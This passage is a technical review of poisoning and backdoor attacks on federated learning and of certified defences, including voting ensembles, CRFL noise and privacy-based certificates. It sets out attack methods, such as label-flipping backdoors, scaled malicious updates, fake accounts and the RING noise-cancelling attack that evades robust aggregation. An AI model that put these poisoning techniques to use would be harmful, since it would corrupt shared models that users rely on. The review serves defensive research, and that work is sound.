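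These results are good evidence that robust rules preserve average accuracy in very large systems. When 1% of clients are malicious, about 40% of the FEMNIST rounds include at least one of them, so their absence alone does not explain the good results. The evidence for plain averaging is weaker because the reported accuracy is the highest from any round. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server would pick its first malicious client only after about 200 of the 500 FEMNIST rounds on average. One such client can ruin an averaged model, but the reported accuracy can still come from an earlier round. An operator would need to test and store the earlier models to get that accuracy.

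The size of the loss under plain averaging is also unclear. For FEMNIST with 0.01% model poisoning, the paper's introduction gives a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section gives a fall of about two points. The 0.01% figure for CIFAR-10 presumably describes how often malicious clients appear, not a fixed group of devices, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

Plain averaging holds up well when attackers can only mislabel data. With 0.1% of clients doing so, it reached 85.1% on CIFAR-10. Without any attack, the median reached only 84.2% and Krum 46.9%, though the trimmed mean reached 86.6%. Mislabeling clients still run ordinary training code, which limits the size of their updates, so averaging dilutes them, whereas a robust rule may discard useful information from honest clients in every round. Averaging's advantage depends on the share of malicious clients and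 on how honest clients' data differ. In the digit experiment by Yin and colleagues, where 5% of clients flipped labels, averaging did much worse than the median.

Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating thousands of hijacked phones is impractical, so their attackers work alone. They suggest that malware could infect many phones without any further communication. The attacker would still have to infect enough phones, and Mouri and colleagues note that successful attacks typically need about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 phones in a system with a million.

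The main limitation of the realism study for individual predictions is that it covers only untargeted attacks and measures only overall accuracy, which does not change when newly wrong predictions are offset by newly correct ones. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues and acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences while barely affecting overall accuracy.

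The proportion of malicious clients in the backdoor experiments is also closer to the proposed limits. Wang and colleagues varied how often a malicious client took part, down to once in every 100 rounds. With at least ten clients per round, that is at most 0.1% of all updates. The backdoor took longer to appear when the malicious client took part less often, but it still appeared if training lasted long enough. They apparently ran this test with plain averaging, so it is evidence about how many malicious clients an attacker needs, but not about whether a robust rule would stop them.

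### Attacks that nobody has tried

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a model's robustness than a successful one. Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model misread digits with a small mark in the corner. Under plain averaging, the model gave the attackers' label to 36.9% of the marked digits, compared with nearly 100% under the three robust rules. When they changed two settings of the attack, the figure for plain averaging rose to 100%. Someone who saw only the first test would have concluded that averaging gave substantial protection.

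The same caution applies to the robust rules tested by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who criticise earlier papers for testing defences only against very preliminary attacks. Their own results cover only attacks that already existed or that they devised, so a rule that loses less than one point against all of these may lose more against a new attack.

All of these studies simulated federated training, and none attacked a deployed system. Companies' training data are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets as substitutes, and the attack on Google's keyboard that Mouri and colleagues describe is hypothetical. The experiments therefore cannot show how often attackers poison real systems. More experiments could not establish a per-input guarantee either, because it must also cover untried attacks.

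## Guarantees for single predictions by voting among separately trained models

Counting the models' votes can guarantee a single prediction. Suppose the server divides the clients into 500 separate groups and trains one model per group, and 400 of the models label a photo "car". Ten malicious clients belong to at most ten groups, so at least 390 models keep that label, whatever those clients send.

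In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong turned this idea into a defence called ensemble federated learning. The server trains many models, each on a random subset of the clients, and predicts the label that gets the most votes. A year later, Cao and colleagues kept this version in *FLCert* and added one that assigns each client to exactly one group. The server can use any federated training method within a group, including plain federated averaging.

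### Why counting is enough

The voting guarantee needs neither a limit D on how far the parameters move nor a limit L_x on how sensitive the scores are. It allows every contaminated model, meaning every model with at least one malicious client in its group, to have any parameters and predict any label.

An uncontaminated model is the same model its group would have produced without the attack, because its clients hold the same data, its training uses the same random seed, and it receives nothing from the other groups. D is zero for this model, so its sensitivity doesn't matter. The server needs only the number of models that could be contaminated, and the proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss or the differences between honest clients.

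Unlike DRACO's majority vote, a vote between models requires no copies of the clients' data. However, honest models can disagree because they are trained on different clients' data, and every honest vote for a wrong label reduces the number of malicious clients that the majority can withstand.

### The certificate for disjoint groups

To form disjoint groups, the server hashes each client's user ID into a group number. The number looks random but is always the same for a given ID. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so a malicious client cannot move to another group.

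Let y be the label that wins the vote on input x without an attack, z the runner-up, and v_y and v_z their vote counts. Ties go to the label that comes earlier in a fixed list. A malicious client does the most damage by switching the vote of its group's model from y to z. With m malicious clients, y therefore has at least v_y − m votes and z has at most v_z + m.

Label y still wins if v_y − m is larger than v_z + m, or if the two are equal and y comes first in the list. The certified security level is therefore

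⌊(v_y − v_z − [z < y]) / 2⌋,

where [z < y] is 1 if z comes before y in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

If y has 400 votes and z has 60, 170 malicious clients can at most force a tie at 230 votes each. Ties go to the label that comes first, so the level is 170 if that is y and 169 if it is z. The level is exact when the groups use federated averaging, because one malicious client can then set its group's model to anything. An attacker with one more client than the level, each in a different group that would have voted for y, can therefore change the label.

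The formula uses the attack-free votes but, as with the score margin, the server can also work from the models it holds after an attack. If it observes 400 votes against 60 and knows that at most 170 clients are malicious, then y would also have won without the attack, assuming y wins ties. To guarantee that no other attack by the same number of clients could have changed the label, the server needs twice the margin, so 400 votes against 60 are enough for up to 85 malicious clients. Unlike the margin condition for a single network, this test requires no unknown constants, but it does require a limit on the number of malicious clients.

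### Split votes

An input on which the models disagree may have a certified level of zero. Voting certificates are therefore consistent with the theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues that malicious clients can raise any training rule's chance of mislabelling an input.

Suppose there are two possible labels and three groups of one client each, and each model mislabels x with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when at least two models are wrong, which happens with probability 2.8%. If one client is malicious and always makes its model vote for the wrong label, the vote is wrong whenever either of the other two models is wrong, and the probability rises to 19%. The theorem guarantees that an attacker can raise it to at least about 9% in this case.

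In 72.9% of honest runs, however, all three models are right, so the certified level is 1 and the attack cannot succeed. All the additional errors come from runs in which the honest vote would have been two to one.

### The certificate for random subsets

With random subsets, a client can belong to several groups, so the server has to work out how many groups m malicious clients could contaminate. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k clients out of n. Of these groups, C(n − m, k) contain no malicious client, so the contaminated share is

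1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

If p_y and p_z are the shares of all possible groups that vote for y and z, the worst attack moves the entire contaminated share from y to z. The gap between them then shrinks by twice that share. Label y therefore keeps its lead if

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has 10 clients, about 18.4% of the groups contain a malicious client. To guarantee the prediction, the top label's share of the vote then has to be more than about 37 percentage points above the runner-up's. With only two labels, the top label needs more than roughly 68.4% of the vote.

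Training a model on every possible group is usually infeasible, since even 100 clients can form about 17 trillion groups of 10. The server instead trains models on a random sample of N groups and uses their votes to calculate a lower limit on p_y that holds with high confidence. It assigns the remainder, 1 minus that limit, to the runner-up.

This caution is expensive. Cao and colleagues allow a probability of 0.001 that any certificate in the whole test set is wrong. With 10,000 test inputs, each certificate may be wrong with a probability of only one in ten million. If all 500 sampled models vote for y, the lower limit on p_y is

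(0.0000001)^(1/500) ≈ 0.9683,

since a smaller share would produce a unanimous sample less than once in ten million times. The certified gap is then 2 × 0.9683 − 1, or about 0.9366. With groups of 10 out of 1,000 clients, 60 malicious clients require a gap of about 0.926 and 61 require about 0.937. Even a unanimous vote therefore cannot cover 61, which is where the certified accuracy reported by Cao, Jia and Gong falls to zero. Covering 20 malicious clients takes at least 395 of the 500 votes, or 79%, instead of the 68.4% that would be enough if the server knew the exact shares.

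Another limitation is that the certificate covers the vote over all C(n, k) groups, whereas the server predicts with only a sample of them. With 1,000 clients and groups of two, a unanimous sample of 500 models gives a certificate against 270 malicious clients. But if the groups use federated averaging, an attacker that knows which groups the server has trained can reverse the sampled vote with at most 251 clients, by placing one in each of 251 groups. The full vote would still favour y. Under attack, the sample is therefore a fair guide to the full vote only if the attacker cannot choose its clients to match the sampled groups, and even then the two votes can have different winners when the remaining lead is small. Disjoint groups avoid this problem because the certificate covers the same models that make the prediction.

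### How many predictions the certificates cover

On handwritten digits (MNIST) divided among 1,000 clients, Cao, Jia and Gong report a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 malicious clients. Cao and colleagues report 81% with 100 malicious clients when the clients are split into 500 disjoint groups of about two each.

The 81% figure applies when all clients draw their digits from the same distribution. It fell to 74% when about half the examples of each digit went to one tenth of the clients. The proof of each certificate holds however the data are distributed among clients, but the distribution affects how many models agree on a label.

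Cao and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-10 photos, smartphone sensor data from 30 people doing everyday activities, and posts by 80,000 Reddit users, where the models predict the next word. The table shows the largest number of malicious clients against which a unanimous vote could guarantee a prediction with disjoint groups. The number of models determines this maximum.

| Data | Clients | Models | Clients per model | Maximum certified level |
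|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Activity recognition | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 |

On all of these datasets, a single model trained with federated averaging did better than voting when no clients were malicious, but its certified accuracy was zero with one malicious client. On the digits and Reddit posts, disjoint groups certified more predictions when few clients were malicious, and random subsets certified more when many were. For the digits, this is because a unanimous vote guarantees a prediction against at most 250 malicious clients with disjoint groups, but 270 with random groups of two. When fewer clients are malicious, this advantage is outweighed by the need to estimate the random subsets' vote shares conservatively from a sample.

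On CIFAR-10 and the activity data, voting among models trained on random subsets certified no predictions against even one malicious client. With 20 models and 10,000 test photos, a unanimous vote puts the lower limit on p_y at 0.45. Another label could therefore still have the majority, so the algorithm abstains on every photo. Certifying a prediction against one malicious client would require 27 unanimous models.

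Cao and colleagues then raised the number of models for the activity data from 15 to 500, still with two clients per model, and certified some predictions against up to 8 malicious clients out of 30. But 30 clients form only 435 pairs, so training one model on each pair would have taken less computation than training 500 on sampled pairs. It would also have given exact vote shares and certificates with no probability of error. A label could then be safe against 8 malicious clients even if 13 of the 435 models voted for the runner-up.

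Cao and colleagues also certified test inputs that carried an attacker's mark, and certified accuracy was similar to that on clean inputs. They explain that the mark is small and has little effect on a model that has never learnt to associate it with a label.

### What the tightness theorem rules out

Cao and colleagues prove that their certificate for random subsets is tight if nothing is known about the base algorithm, the method that trains each group's model. For any input and any set of malicious clients larger than the input's certified level, there is a base algorithm that is consistent with the measured limits on the vote shares but for which the attack changes the winner or produces a tie.

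The proof constructs this algorithm as a lookup table. It checks which clients are in the group and returns a label chosen so that contaminated groups vote for y before the attack, as far as the vote shares permit, and for z afterwards. No sensible training method works like this. The theorem shows that no larger certificate can be derived from the vote shares alone, but it leaves open whether a few additional malicious clients could change a label when the groups use an aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean.

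Extra knowledge about the base algorithm can therefore help. Suppose each group's training guaranteed that one malicious client could not change the label the group's model gives x. An attacker would then need two clients in a group to change its vote, so a prediction certified against 20 malicious clients would be certified against 41. Regularised linear classifiers trained with a robust aggregation rule can provide this guarantee when honest clients are similar enough and the margin on x is large. Cao and colleagues say that not using any knowledge of the task or the base algorithm is a limitation of their method.

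### Robust rules inside the groups

The certificate does not account for any protection from a robust aggregation rule inside a group, because it treats a group with even one malicious client as compromised. The choice of rule can still affect the certificate by changing the quality of the models trained without an attack.

Cao and colleagues compared aggregation rules on the digits with 200 groups, because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are not defined for groups of two. Federated averaging, the trimmed mean and the median gave about the same certified accuracy. Krum gave lower certified accuracy because it uses only one client's update per round and so trains less accurate models. FLTrust gave the highest when few clients were malicious. It compares each client's update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data, here 100 examples.

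Robust rules can also help when an attack exceeds the certified level. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applied disjoint groups to agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It divided 30 agents into five groups and made nine of the agents malicious. With five models, the certificate covers at most two malicious agents, so it gave no guarantee against this attack.

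The vote nevertheless withstood every attack Fang and colleagues tried when the groups used robust rules, but it failed when the groups used plain averaging. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An attack that turns the aggregate in a wrong direction cut the reward of a single policy from 500 to 101.4, even though the policy was trained with a robust rule designed for this kind of learning. When five groups trained with the same rule and voted, the reward stayed at 500. Voting still worked when 40% of the agents were malicious. A vote can therefore be useful well beyond its certified level, at least against known untargeted attacks. Fang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

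For choices between separate actions, such as left or right, the certificate has the same formula as the one for labels. It applies to one situation at a time, but balancing a pole takes hundreds of actions in a row. If the attack changes one action, the cart ends up in a different position, and certificates for the positions it would otherwise have reached no longer help. A guarantee for the whole run therefore requires a certificate for every situation along the way.

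When an action is a number, such as the force on the cart, models rarely agree exactly, so a majority vote makes no sense. Fang and colleagues use the geometric median of the models' actions instead and prove that m malicious agents can move it by at most

2w·(N − m) / (N − 2m),

where N is the number of models, m is below N/2, and w is the largest distance between any model's attack-free action and their median. With five models, one malicious agent can change the action by up to 2.67w, and two can change it by up to 6w. This guarantee limits the change for a particular input without ruling it out, and it's only useful when the honest models nearly agree.

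### Weaker models and rare data

More groups can outvote more malicious clients, but each model then trains on data from fewer clients. With 500 groups, a digit-recognition model trains on about 120 images instead of 60,000. Cao and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack falls as the number of groups grows, so an operator has to give up some of that accuracy to protect against larger attacks.

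The loss is greatest when only a few clients have the relevant data. Suppose five hospitals have records of a rare disease, and up to two clients may be malicious. Five hospitals are enough in principle, but if the server trains 20 models on disjoint groups of clients, at most five models are trained on any of these records. If the other 15 all predict the same wrong diagnosis, they win the vote, and the certificate guarantees that the malicious clients cannot change that wrong diagnosis.

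If each of five groups contained one informative hospital, all five models could learn the disease. A unanimous vote would then guarantee the prediction against both malicious clients. Random assignment puts exactly one of the five hospitals in each group only about 4% of the time.

*CARVY-FL* tries to create such mixed groups. Each client trains for one pass over its data and sends the resulting update to the server, which clusters clients with similar updates. The server then builds each group by taking one client from every cluster.

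The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of each of five types, and each type held only two of the ten digits. When the server randomly assigns five clients to a group, the group has no examples of a given digit about 32% of the time, so on average 13 or 14 of the 20 models have seen that digit. If the others all vote for one wrong label, the lead is about seven votes, enough for a certified level of 3. In a mixed grouping, where each group has one client of each type, all 20 models have seen every digit, and the level can reach 9 or 10.

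The results fit this estimate. With 50 images per client, certified accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 60% for up to 9 malicious clients with mixed groups, but only up to 3 with random groups. Without an attack, the two methods were about equally accurate (90.2% and 89.7%). Grouping similar clients together gave only 26.7%, because a model trained only on zeros and ones labels a seven as a zero or a one.

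*CARVY-FL* also reports that certified accuracy depends heavily on the random assignment. With four malicious clients, the standard deviation was around 10 percentage points with random groups and about one point with mixed groups. Cao and colleagues found little variation over 50 random assignments, but they used 500 groups and their clients differed less. On pictures of clothes, the clustering step failed in one of ten trials at two of the four data sizes. At those two sizes, results varied more with mixed groups than with random groups, although even the failed trials had higher certified accuracy than random grouping.

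A more serious weakness of the mixed groups is that malicious clients can influence them. *CARVY-FL* acknowledges that a client can manipulate its first update to end up in a different cluster, which is impossible when the server assigns groups by hashing user IDs. It argues that certified accuracy already assumes the worst placement of the malicious clients. This assumption covers a malicious client that chooses its own group, but one strange update can also change the clusters and so reassign honest clients. A single malicious client could then affect many models, including some whose groups it never joins, while the proof assumes it affects only one. The certified levels therefore hold only if malicious clients behave honestly until the server has formed the groups.

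*CARVY-FL* also tested a real backdoor attack, in which the malicious clients spread across as many groups as possible. With 500 training images per client and 8 malicious clients, mixed groups reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% on images of digits and 40% on images of clothes compared with hashed groups. With 10 or 11 malicious clients, mixed groups sometimes did worse than hashed groups. Ten malicious clients could reach half of the 20 mixed groups, whereas hashing put them in 8.7 groups on average.

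### Fake accounts

A certificate holds up to a certain number of malicious accounts, and one person may control many accounts. With disjoint groups, a newly registered account changes only the group it joins, so the proof covers both accounts that an attacker adds and honest accounts that an attacker takes over. But a vote can never withstand more malicious accounts than half the number of models, however many honest clients there are. An attacker who can choose user IDs needs at most 251 fake accounts to control a vote among 500 models. If IDs are assigned randomly, the attacker needs about 350 on average to reach 251 different groups.

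The number of models needed is a problem for very large systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker might control 100,000 phones out of a billion (0.01%). Tolerating that many would require at least 200,000 models, each trained on a disjoint group of phones.

Random subsets scale better because their certificate depends on the malicious share and the size of the groups. If each group has 5,000 phones, a malicious share of 0.01% contaminates about 39% of the groups, and the vote gap has to exceed about 0.79. A nearly unanimous vote among 500 models can certify a gap that large. Because the vote is sampled, however, the certificate still holds only if the attacker cannot choose its phones after learning which groups the server has trained.

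### Random seeds and costs

The proof requires that an uncontaminated group would have produced the same model without the attack. The fixed random seed is meant to ensure this, and Cao and colleagues let groups use different seeds or even different training methods. But a fixed seed doesn't stop real phones from losing their connection or different chips from rounding numbers differently, which may be enough to change many predictions. The proof still holds if these accidents would have happened in the same way without the attack, but an operator that repeats the training may get different votes and certificates.

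Training many models need not increase the clients' work. With disjoint groups, each client helps to train only one model. With 500 random groups of 10 out of 1,000 clients, each client helps to train five on average. Models for small groups also converge faster. On the digits, a group's model took fewer than 100 rounds, while a single model for all clients took about 1,000. When Cao and colleagues trained disjoint groups with the same communication and computation per client as a single model, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 73%, compared with 74% after much longer training.

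After training, the server has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel, which is feasible in a data centre but much less so on a phone. If a keyboard model takes up 5 megabytes, 500 of them take up 2.5 gigabytes.

Very small groups also weaken privacy. When two clients of equal weight train a model by federated averaging, each receives the average of their updates every round. Each can then double that average and subtract its own update to recover the other's exactly. Larger groups hide individual updates better, but splitting a fixed number of clients into larger disjoint groups yields fewer models, which lowers the maximum certified level.

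## Guarantees from added noise, privacy and bounds on reachable parameters

When separately trained models vote, each model is trained on only a small part of the clients' data. Other methods use all the data in one training process and still allow provable guarantees about predictions. Most of them add random noise, which makes an attacked model harder to distinguish from an attack-free one.

### A vote among noisy copies of one model

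*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) changes ordinary federated averaging in two places. After each round, the server shrinks the parameter vector if it exceeds a maximum length, then adds a little Gaussian noise to every parameter. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the global model, adds fresh noise to each, and predicts the label that most copies give.

If the poisoned parameters w' are close to the attack-free parameters w compared with the noise, noisy copies of the two models look much the same, and so do their votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter. Among all possible noisy copies of w', let p_y be the share that votes for the winning label y and p_z the share that votes for the runner-up z. The attack-free model's vote then has the same winner whenever

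‖w' − w‖ ≤ σ·√(−2·ln(1 − (√p_y − √p_z)²)).

With 70% of the vote for y and 10% for z, the parameters may differ by up to 0.79σ. A unanimous vote doesn't allow much more, because the server has only 1,000 copies and must estimate the true shares cautiously. At a 0.1% risk of error, a unanimous vote implies that p_y is at least 0.94 and p_z at most 0.06, which allows a difference of 1.23σ. With σ = 0.01, as in most of the experiments, the limit is 0.012.

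This condition applies to any model, and it replaces both the score margin and the sensitivity L_x with vote shares that the server can measure. But the model has to work despite the noise. With a million parameters, the noise vector is about 1,000σ long, roughly 800 times the largest parameter difference for which the vote can guarantee the prediction. The model may still work, because a random change to the parameters usually does much less damage than a change of the same length aimed at a particular input.

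### Where the parameter bound comes from

The vote turns a parameter bound into a label guarantee, so the bound has to be derived first. Xie and colleagues derive one for a specific attack, in which the malicious clients attack together in a single round and train honestly in every other round. In the attack round, they add a mark to some of their examples, run the prescribed training code, and multiply their updates by a fixed factor before sending them.

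With one malicious client, the attack moves the parameters by at most twice the product of

- the client's weight in the average
- the factor by which it scales up its update
- its number of local steps and the step size
- the share of marked examples in each batch
- the largest change the mark can make to one example's gradient.

If the loss is convex and the steps are small, later honest rounds can't increase the distance between two runs that receive the same noise, so the bound still holds at the end of training.

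In the default experiment on handwritten digits, 20 clients train a logistic regression model. The malicious client scales its update by 10, takes 30 steps of size 0.001 and marks 5% of each batch. A mark of length 0.1 can change an example's gradient by about 0.41, so the attack moves the parameters by at most

2 × 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.0006.

With a unanimous vote, the guarantee covers 0.012, so it would cover a mark about 20 times as long. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn three black pixels white.

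However, this calculation uses Xie and colleagues' constant for the gradient, which assumes that labels stay the same, while the malicious clients in the experiments also relabel their marked digits as zeros. Relabelling affects the gradient more than the mark does. A typical digit image has a length of about 9, and changing its label changes the gradient by about 13. With 13 in place of 0.41, the product is about 0.02, which is too large for even a unanimous vote to guarantee the prediction. The general theorem allows for changed labels, so the problem is the constant rather than the method, but the reported certificates do not cover the whole attack.

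Xie and colleagues also conclude that the certified mark can grow without limit as honest training continues after the attack. The theorem contains a factor below 1 for every later round, but with their settings each factor is within 10^(−8000) of 1. They attribute the lack of growth in their experiments to numerical problems, but the product of these factors would hardly shrink even if it were computed exactly. The factors would be useful only if the noise had a far larger norm than the parameter vector.

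### Attacks outside the CRFL theorem

Cao and colleagues object that CRFL covers one particular backdoor attack with bounded changes to the data, and that a single malicious client can break the defence with a different attack. CRFL's assumptions support this objection, because the certificate depends on how many clients attack, how much they scale their updates and how many examples they alter, and the server can't observe any of these.

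Under plain averaging, one client can attack in the last round by sending an update that sets the average to any vector. The server shrinks that vector if it is too long, but shrinking all the parameters of a logistic regression model by the same factor leaves its predicted labels unchanged. Adding noise of 0.01 per parameter would also leave most of those labels unchanged. The model's noisy copies could then vote almost unanimously for the attacker's label, and the server would issue meaningless certificates.

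Xie and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to attacks that recur at fixed intervals. This would relax the restriction to one round, but not the limits on what clients send. Their theorem also requires convex losses. They say that how to efficiently calculate the gradient's sensitivity to the data is an open question for general neural networks.

The certified marks were much larger when the server used a robust aggregation rule that gives suspicious clients less weight. Combining the two approaches this way is natural, but the larger certificates need their own proof, because the theorem treats the clients' weights as fixed, whereas a robust rule also changes the honest clients' weights in response to an attack.

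More noise widens the certificates and lowers accuracy. *CRFL* reports this trade-off on digits, letters and loan records. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer backdoor attack, F3BA, and found that enough noise to cover the attacker's mark stopped the attack, but with a "huge sacrifice on accuracy". In a comparison by *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), CRFL's ordinary accuracy was 64 to 74% and its certified accuracy 59 to 70%. This certified accuracy is for a limited change in the data, so it can't be compared with the certified accuracy of a voting defence, which is for a number of clients behaving arbitrarily.

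### Limiting each client's influence through privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a random procedure can depend on any one contributor. In the client-level version, the server shortens each client's update to a maximum length, adds the updates together, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum in every round. Take two sets of clients, C and C', that differ in a single client. Training satisfies the definition with parameters ε and δ if, for every set E of possible models,

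P(training on C gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε · P(training on C' gives a model in E) + δ.

If ε and δ are small, nobody can tell much from the finished model about whether a particular client took part, so that client can't have had much effect on the model.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this limit into a per-input guarantee. They predict the label with the highest average probability over all the random choices in training. Let f_y be that average for the predicted label y, and f_z the average for the runner-up. One malicious client can lower f_y to no less than e^(−ε)·(f_y − δ) and raise f_z to no more than e^ε·f_z + δ. The label is therefore safe if

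f_y > e^(2ε)·f_z + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

These limits compound with each additional malicious client. The guarantee holds against m of them as long as

m < (1/2ε) · ln[(f_y·(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (f_z·(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The theorem does not require a convex loss or a limit on the sensitivity of the scores. It holds for any updates and any collusion among clients, because the server clips every update it receives. The server must be honest, since it sees the raw updates and adds the noise.

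Stronger privacy helps only up to a point, because it requires more noise, which can make the model less confident. With δ = 0.0029 and a model that is completely certain of its answer, ε = 0.63 gives a limit of 4.5, so the guarantee covers 4 malicious clients. Lowering ε to 0.1 would raise the limit to 18 if the model stayed certain. But if the added noise reduces the model's confidence to 60% for its answer and 40% for the alternative, the limit falls to 1.9 and the guarantee covers only one malicious client.

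The experiments show the same pattern. With 200 clients and a model trained to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, Xie and colleagues report that the certificates covered the most malicious clients, about 4, at an ε of 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate. Elsewhere they give about 5 at an ε of 0.4, so the exact optimum is unclear. For telling photos of planes from photos of birds, the best ε was 0.15, and they had to start from a network already trained on other photos. When the clients' data differed more, the model became less confident and the certificates covered fewer malicious clients.

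The four clients were 2% of the 200, and the task had only two labels. The digit experiment with disjoint groups had ten labels, and voting certified 81% of its predictions when 10% of the clients were malicious.

### What the privacy certificate costs

f_y and f_z are averages over all possible training runs, so the server has to estimate them by repeating the training. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models, and the figure of about 4 malicious clients is correct only if the averages over those models are exact. At 99% confidence, each estimate may be off by about 0.05. With that error, the guarantee at ε = 0.63 would cover only 2 malicious clients, even if all 1,000 models predicted the same label with full confidence.

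Repeated training also weakens privacy. Each run reveals a little more about the clients' data, and by the simplest accounting the values of ε add up, so a thousand runs at 0.63 total 630, which gives no meaningful privacy. The robustness certificate still holds because it requires the privacy limit only for each run separately. An operator who wants both guarantees has to train fewer models and accept less confidence in the certificates. On the photos, Xie and colleagues report a certificate against 4 malicious clients with a total ε of 10.15, but with only 80% confidence.

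The guarantee also depends on what counts as a single change. Privacy figures are often defined for the addition or removal of one client. A malicious client replaces an honest contribution with a bad one, which amounts to a removal and an addition. If ε is defined for only one of these, each malicious client counts as two changes, and a limit of 4.5 changes covers 2 malicious clients instead of 4.

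Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's average success. The attacker wants to reduce some loss, such as the model's error in giving marked photos the attacker's label. If this loss is high without the attack, a few malicious clients can't bring it close to zero. In their tests, stronger privacy always improved this second guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the average over the attacker's chosen inputs, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any one of them.

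### When the clients add the noise themselves

Many systems instead protect individual training examples. Each client limits every example's effect on its gradient and adds noise before sending anything to the server, so clients don't have to trust the server with raw updates. The same formula then gives a certificate, but m counts altered training examples rather than malicious clients.

This version assumes that even attackers run the private training code correctly and tamper only with their data. Xie and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that phones often run a fixed program that the user cannot easily change. In their digit experiment with ten clients, the certificates covered at most about 12 altered examples, and a client that can send any update can do more than that.

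*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious clients that don't follow the code for adding noise. Clients that leave out the noise can plant a strong backdoor, but some defences detect that their updates differ from honest ones. Clients that add the noise honestly are harder to detect, but the noise weakens the backdoor. The paper's attack, RING, avoids this trade-off by using noise that cancels out. Each malicious client draws random noise, then subtracts the average of the group's noise. In a group of four, each client's resulting noise has three quarters of the variance of honest noise, so the updates look similar to honest ones. The four noise vectors add up to zero, so they don't weaken the backdoor when the updates are averaged.

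The RING attack succeeded in an average of 90.3% of attempts against six defences, including MultiKrum, when 20% of the 120 clients were malicious. The added noise can also make a robust rule reject honest updates more often than malicious ones. In one digit-recognition test, four of the 30 clients in each round were malicious and left out the noise. MultiKrum kept 98% of their updates but only 61% of the honest ones, probably because updates without noise lie closer together. Li and colleagues also tested countermeasures to RING, but each reduced accuracy or privacy.

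None of this contradicts the privacy theorems. The client-level theorem requires the server to shorten each client's update and add the noise, which it did not do here. The theorem about altered examples requires the attackers to follow the protocol, and they broke it. There were also far too many malicious clients, and the privacy was too weak, for either theorem to guarantee much, with ε set to 5 on the digits and 20 on the colour photos. Even if every client followed the protocol and the model were completely certain, the formula with δ = 0.00001 would guarantee a prediction against only one altered training example at ε = 5 and none at ε = 20.

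The attack shows that privacy noise can fail to protect a model from backdoors, depending on who adds it. An operator who relies on the certificate has to be able to ensure that the noise is added.

### Calculating every model an attack could produce

A defender can try to calculate every model an attack could produce, instead of using noise to hide the difference between two models. Suppose training fits one parameter w to ten examples, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. Every honest example has the gradient w − 1, and an attacker can replace one example. The training code limits each gradient to between −1 and 1.

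In the first step, the nine honest examples each contribute a gradient of −1, and the tenth contributes something between −1 and 1. The new w is therefore between 0.08 and 0.1. The defender doesn't know the exact value of w, so for the second step it uses the smallest and largest gradients possible for w in this range. This puts w between 0.151 and 0.193, while training without the attack would give 0.19. If the model labels a photo "car" whenever w is above 0.15, every reachable model labels it "car", so the attack can't change the label.

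The true range after two steps is slightly narrower, from 0.153 to 0.191. The calculation combines the lowest w with a gradient that occurs only at the highest w, so it includes some models that no attack can produce. A photo with a threshold of 0.152 is safe, but the calculation can't prove it. These errors carry over into later steps and can grow quickly in a deep network, where the range for each layer depends on the ranges for the others.

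Computer scientists call this kind of calculation abstract interpretation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) credits Sosnin and colleagues with extending it to gradient-based training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). The approach gives the distance D that general theorems do not provide for neural networks, and it applies to the actual training run. It can also check the labels directly over the calculated range, without a separate limit on sensitivity.

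However, it is designed for central training. The calculation covers how each honest example's gradient could vary over the whole range of w, so it needs all of those examples, which a federated server doesn't hold. Clients could calculate their own ranges and send them to the server, but malicious clients could send false ones, so a federated version would need a robust way to combine the ranges.

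### Random samples and noisy data in central training

Rose and Oprea study how to combine several sources of random noise in a single certificate. Their defence trains many models, each on a random sample of the training examples, and adds noise to the features and labels of those examples and to the test input. It then predicts the label with the highest average score.

The attacker may alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and slightly alter the test input, but may not add or delete examples. To measure the attack's effect, the proof compares the distribution of noisy samples with and without the attack. It uses f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions that includes the one used in CRFL's proof.

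A direct comparison would be very hard because there are so many possible samples, so Rose and Oprea group them by how many altered examples they contain. Samples with no altered examples are the same in both cases and contribute nothing, unless the attacker also changes the test input. Noise hides part of any remaining change. The proof sets a limit for each group and adds up these limits, weighting each by how often samples in that group occur. This recovers several earlier certificates exactly and extends them to attackers who make limited changes to a limited number of examples.

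The framework assumes one central training set, so it doesn't directly cover federated learning. The sampling step could carry over if it drew clients instead of examples, which again means voting among models trained on random groups of clients. The noise is harder to transfer because a malicious client can change its data by any amount, and the server can't make it add noise to data the server never sees.

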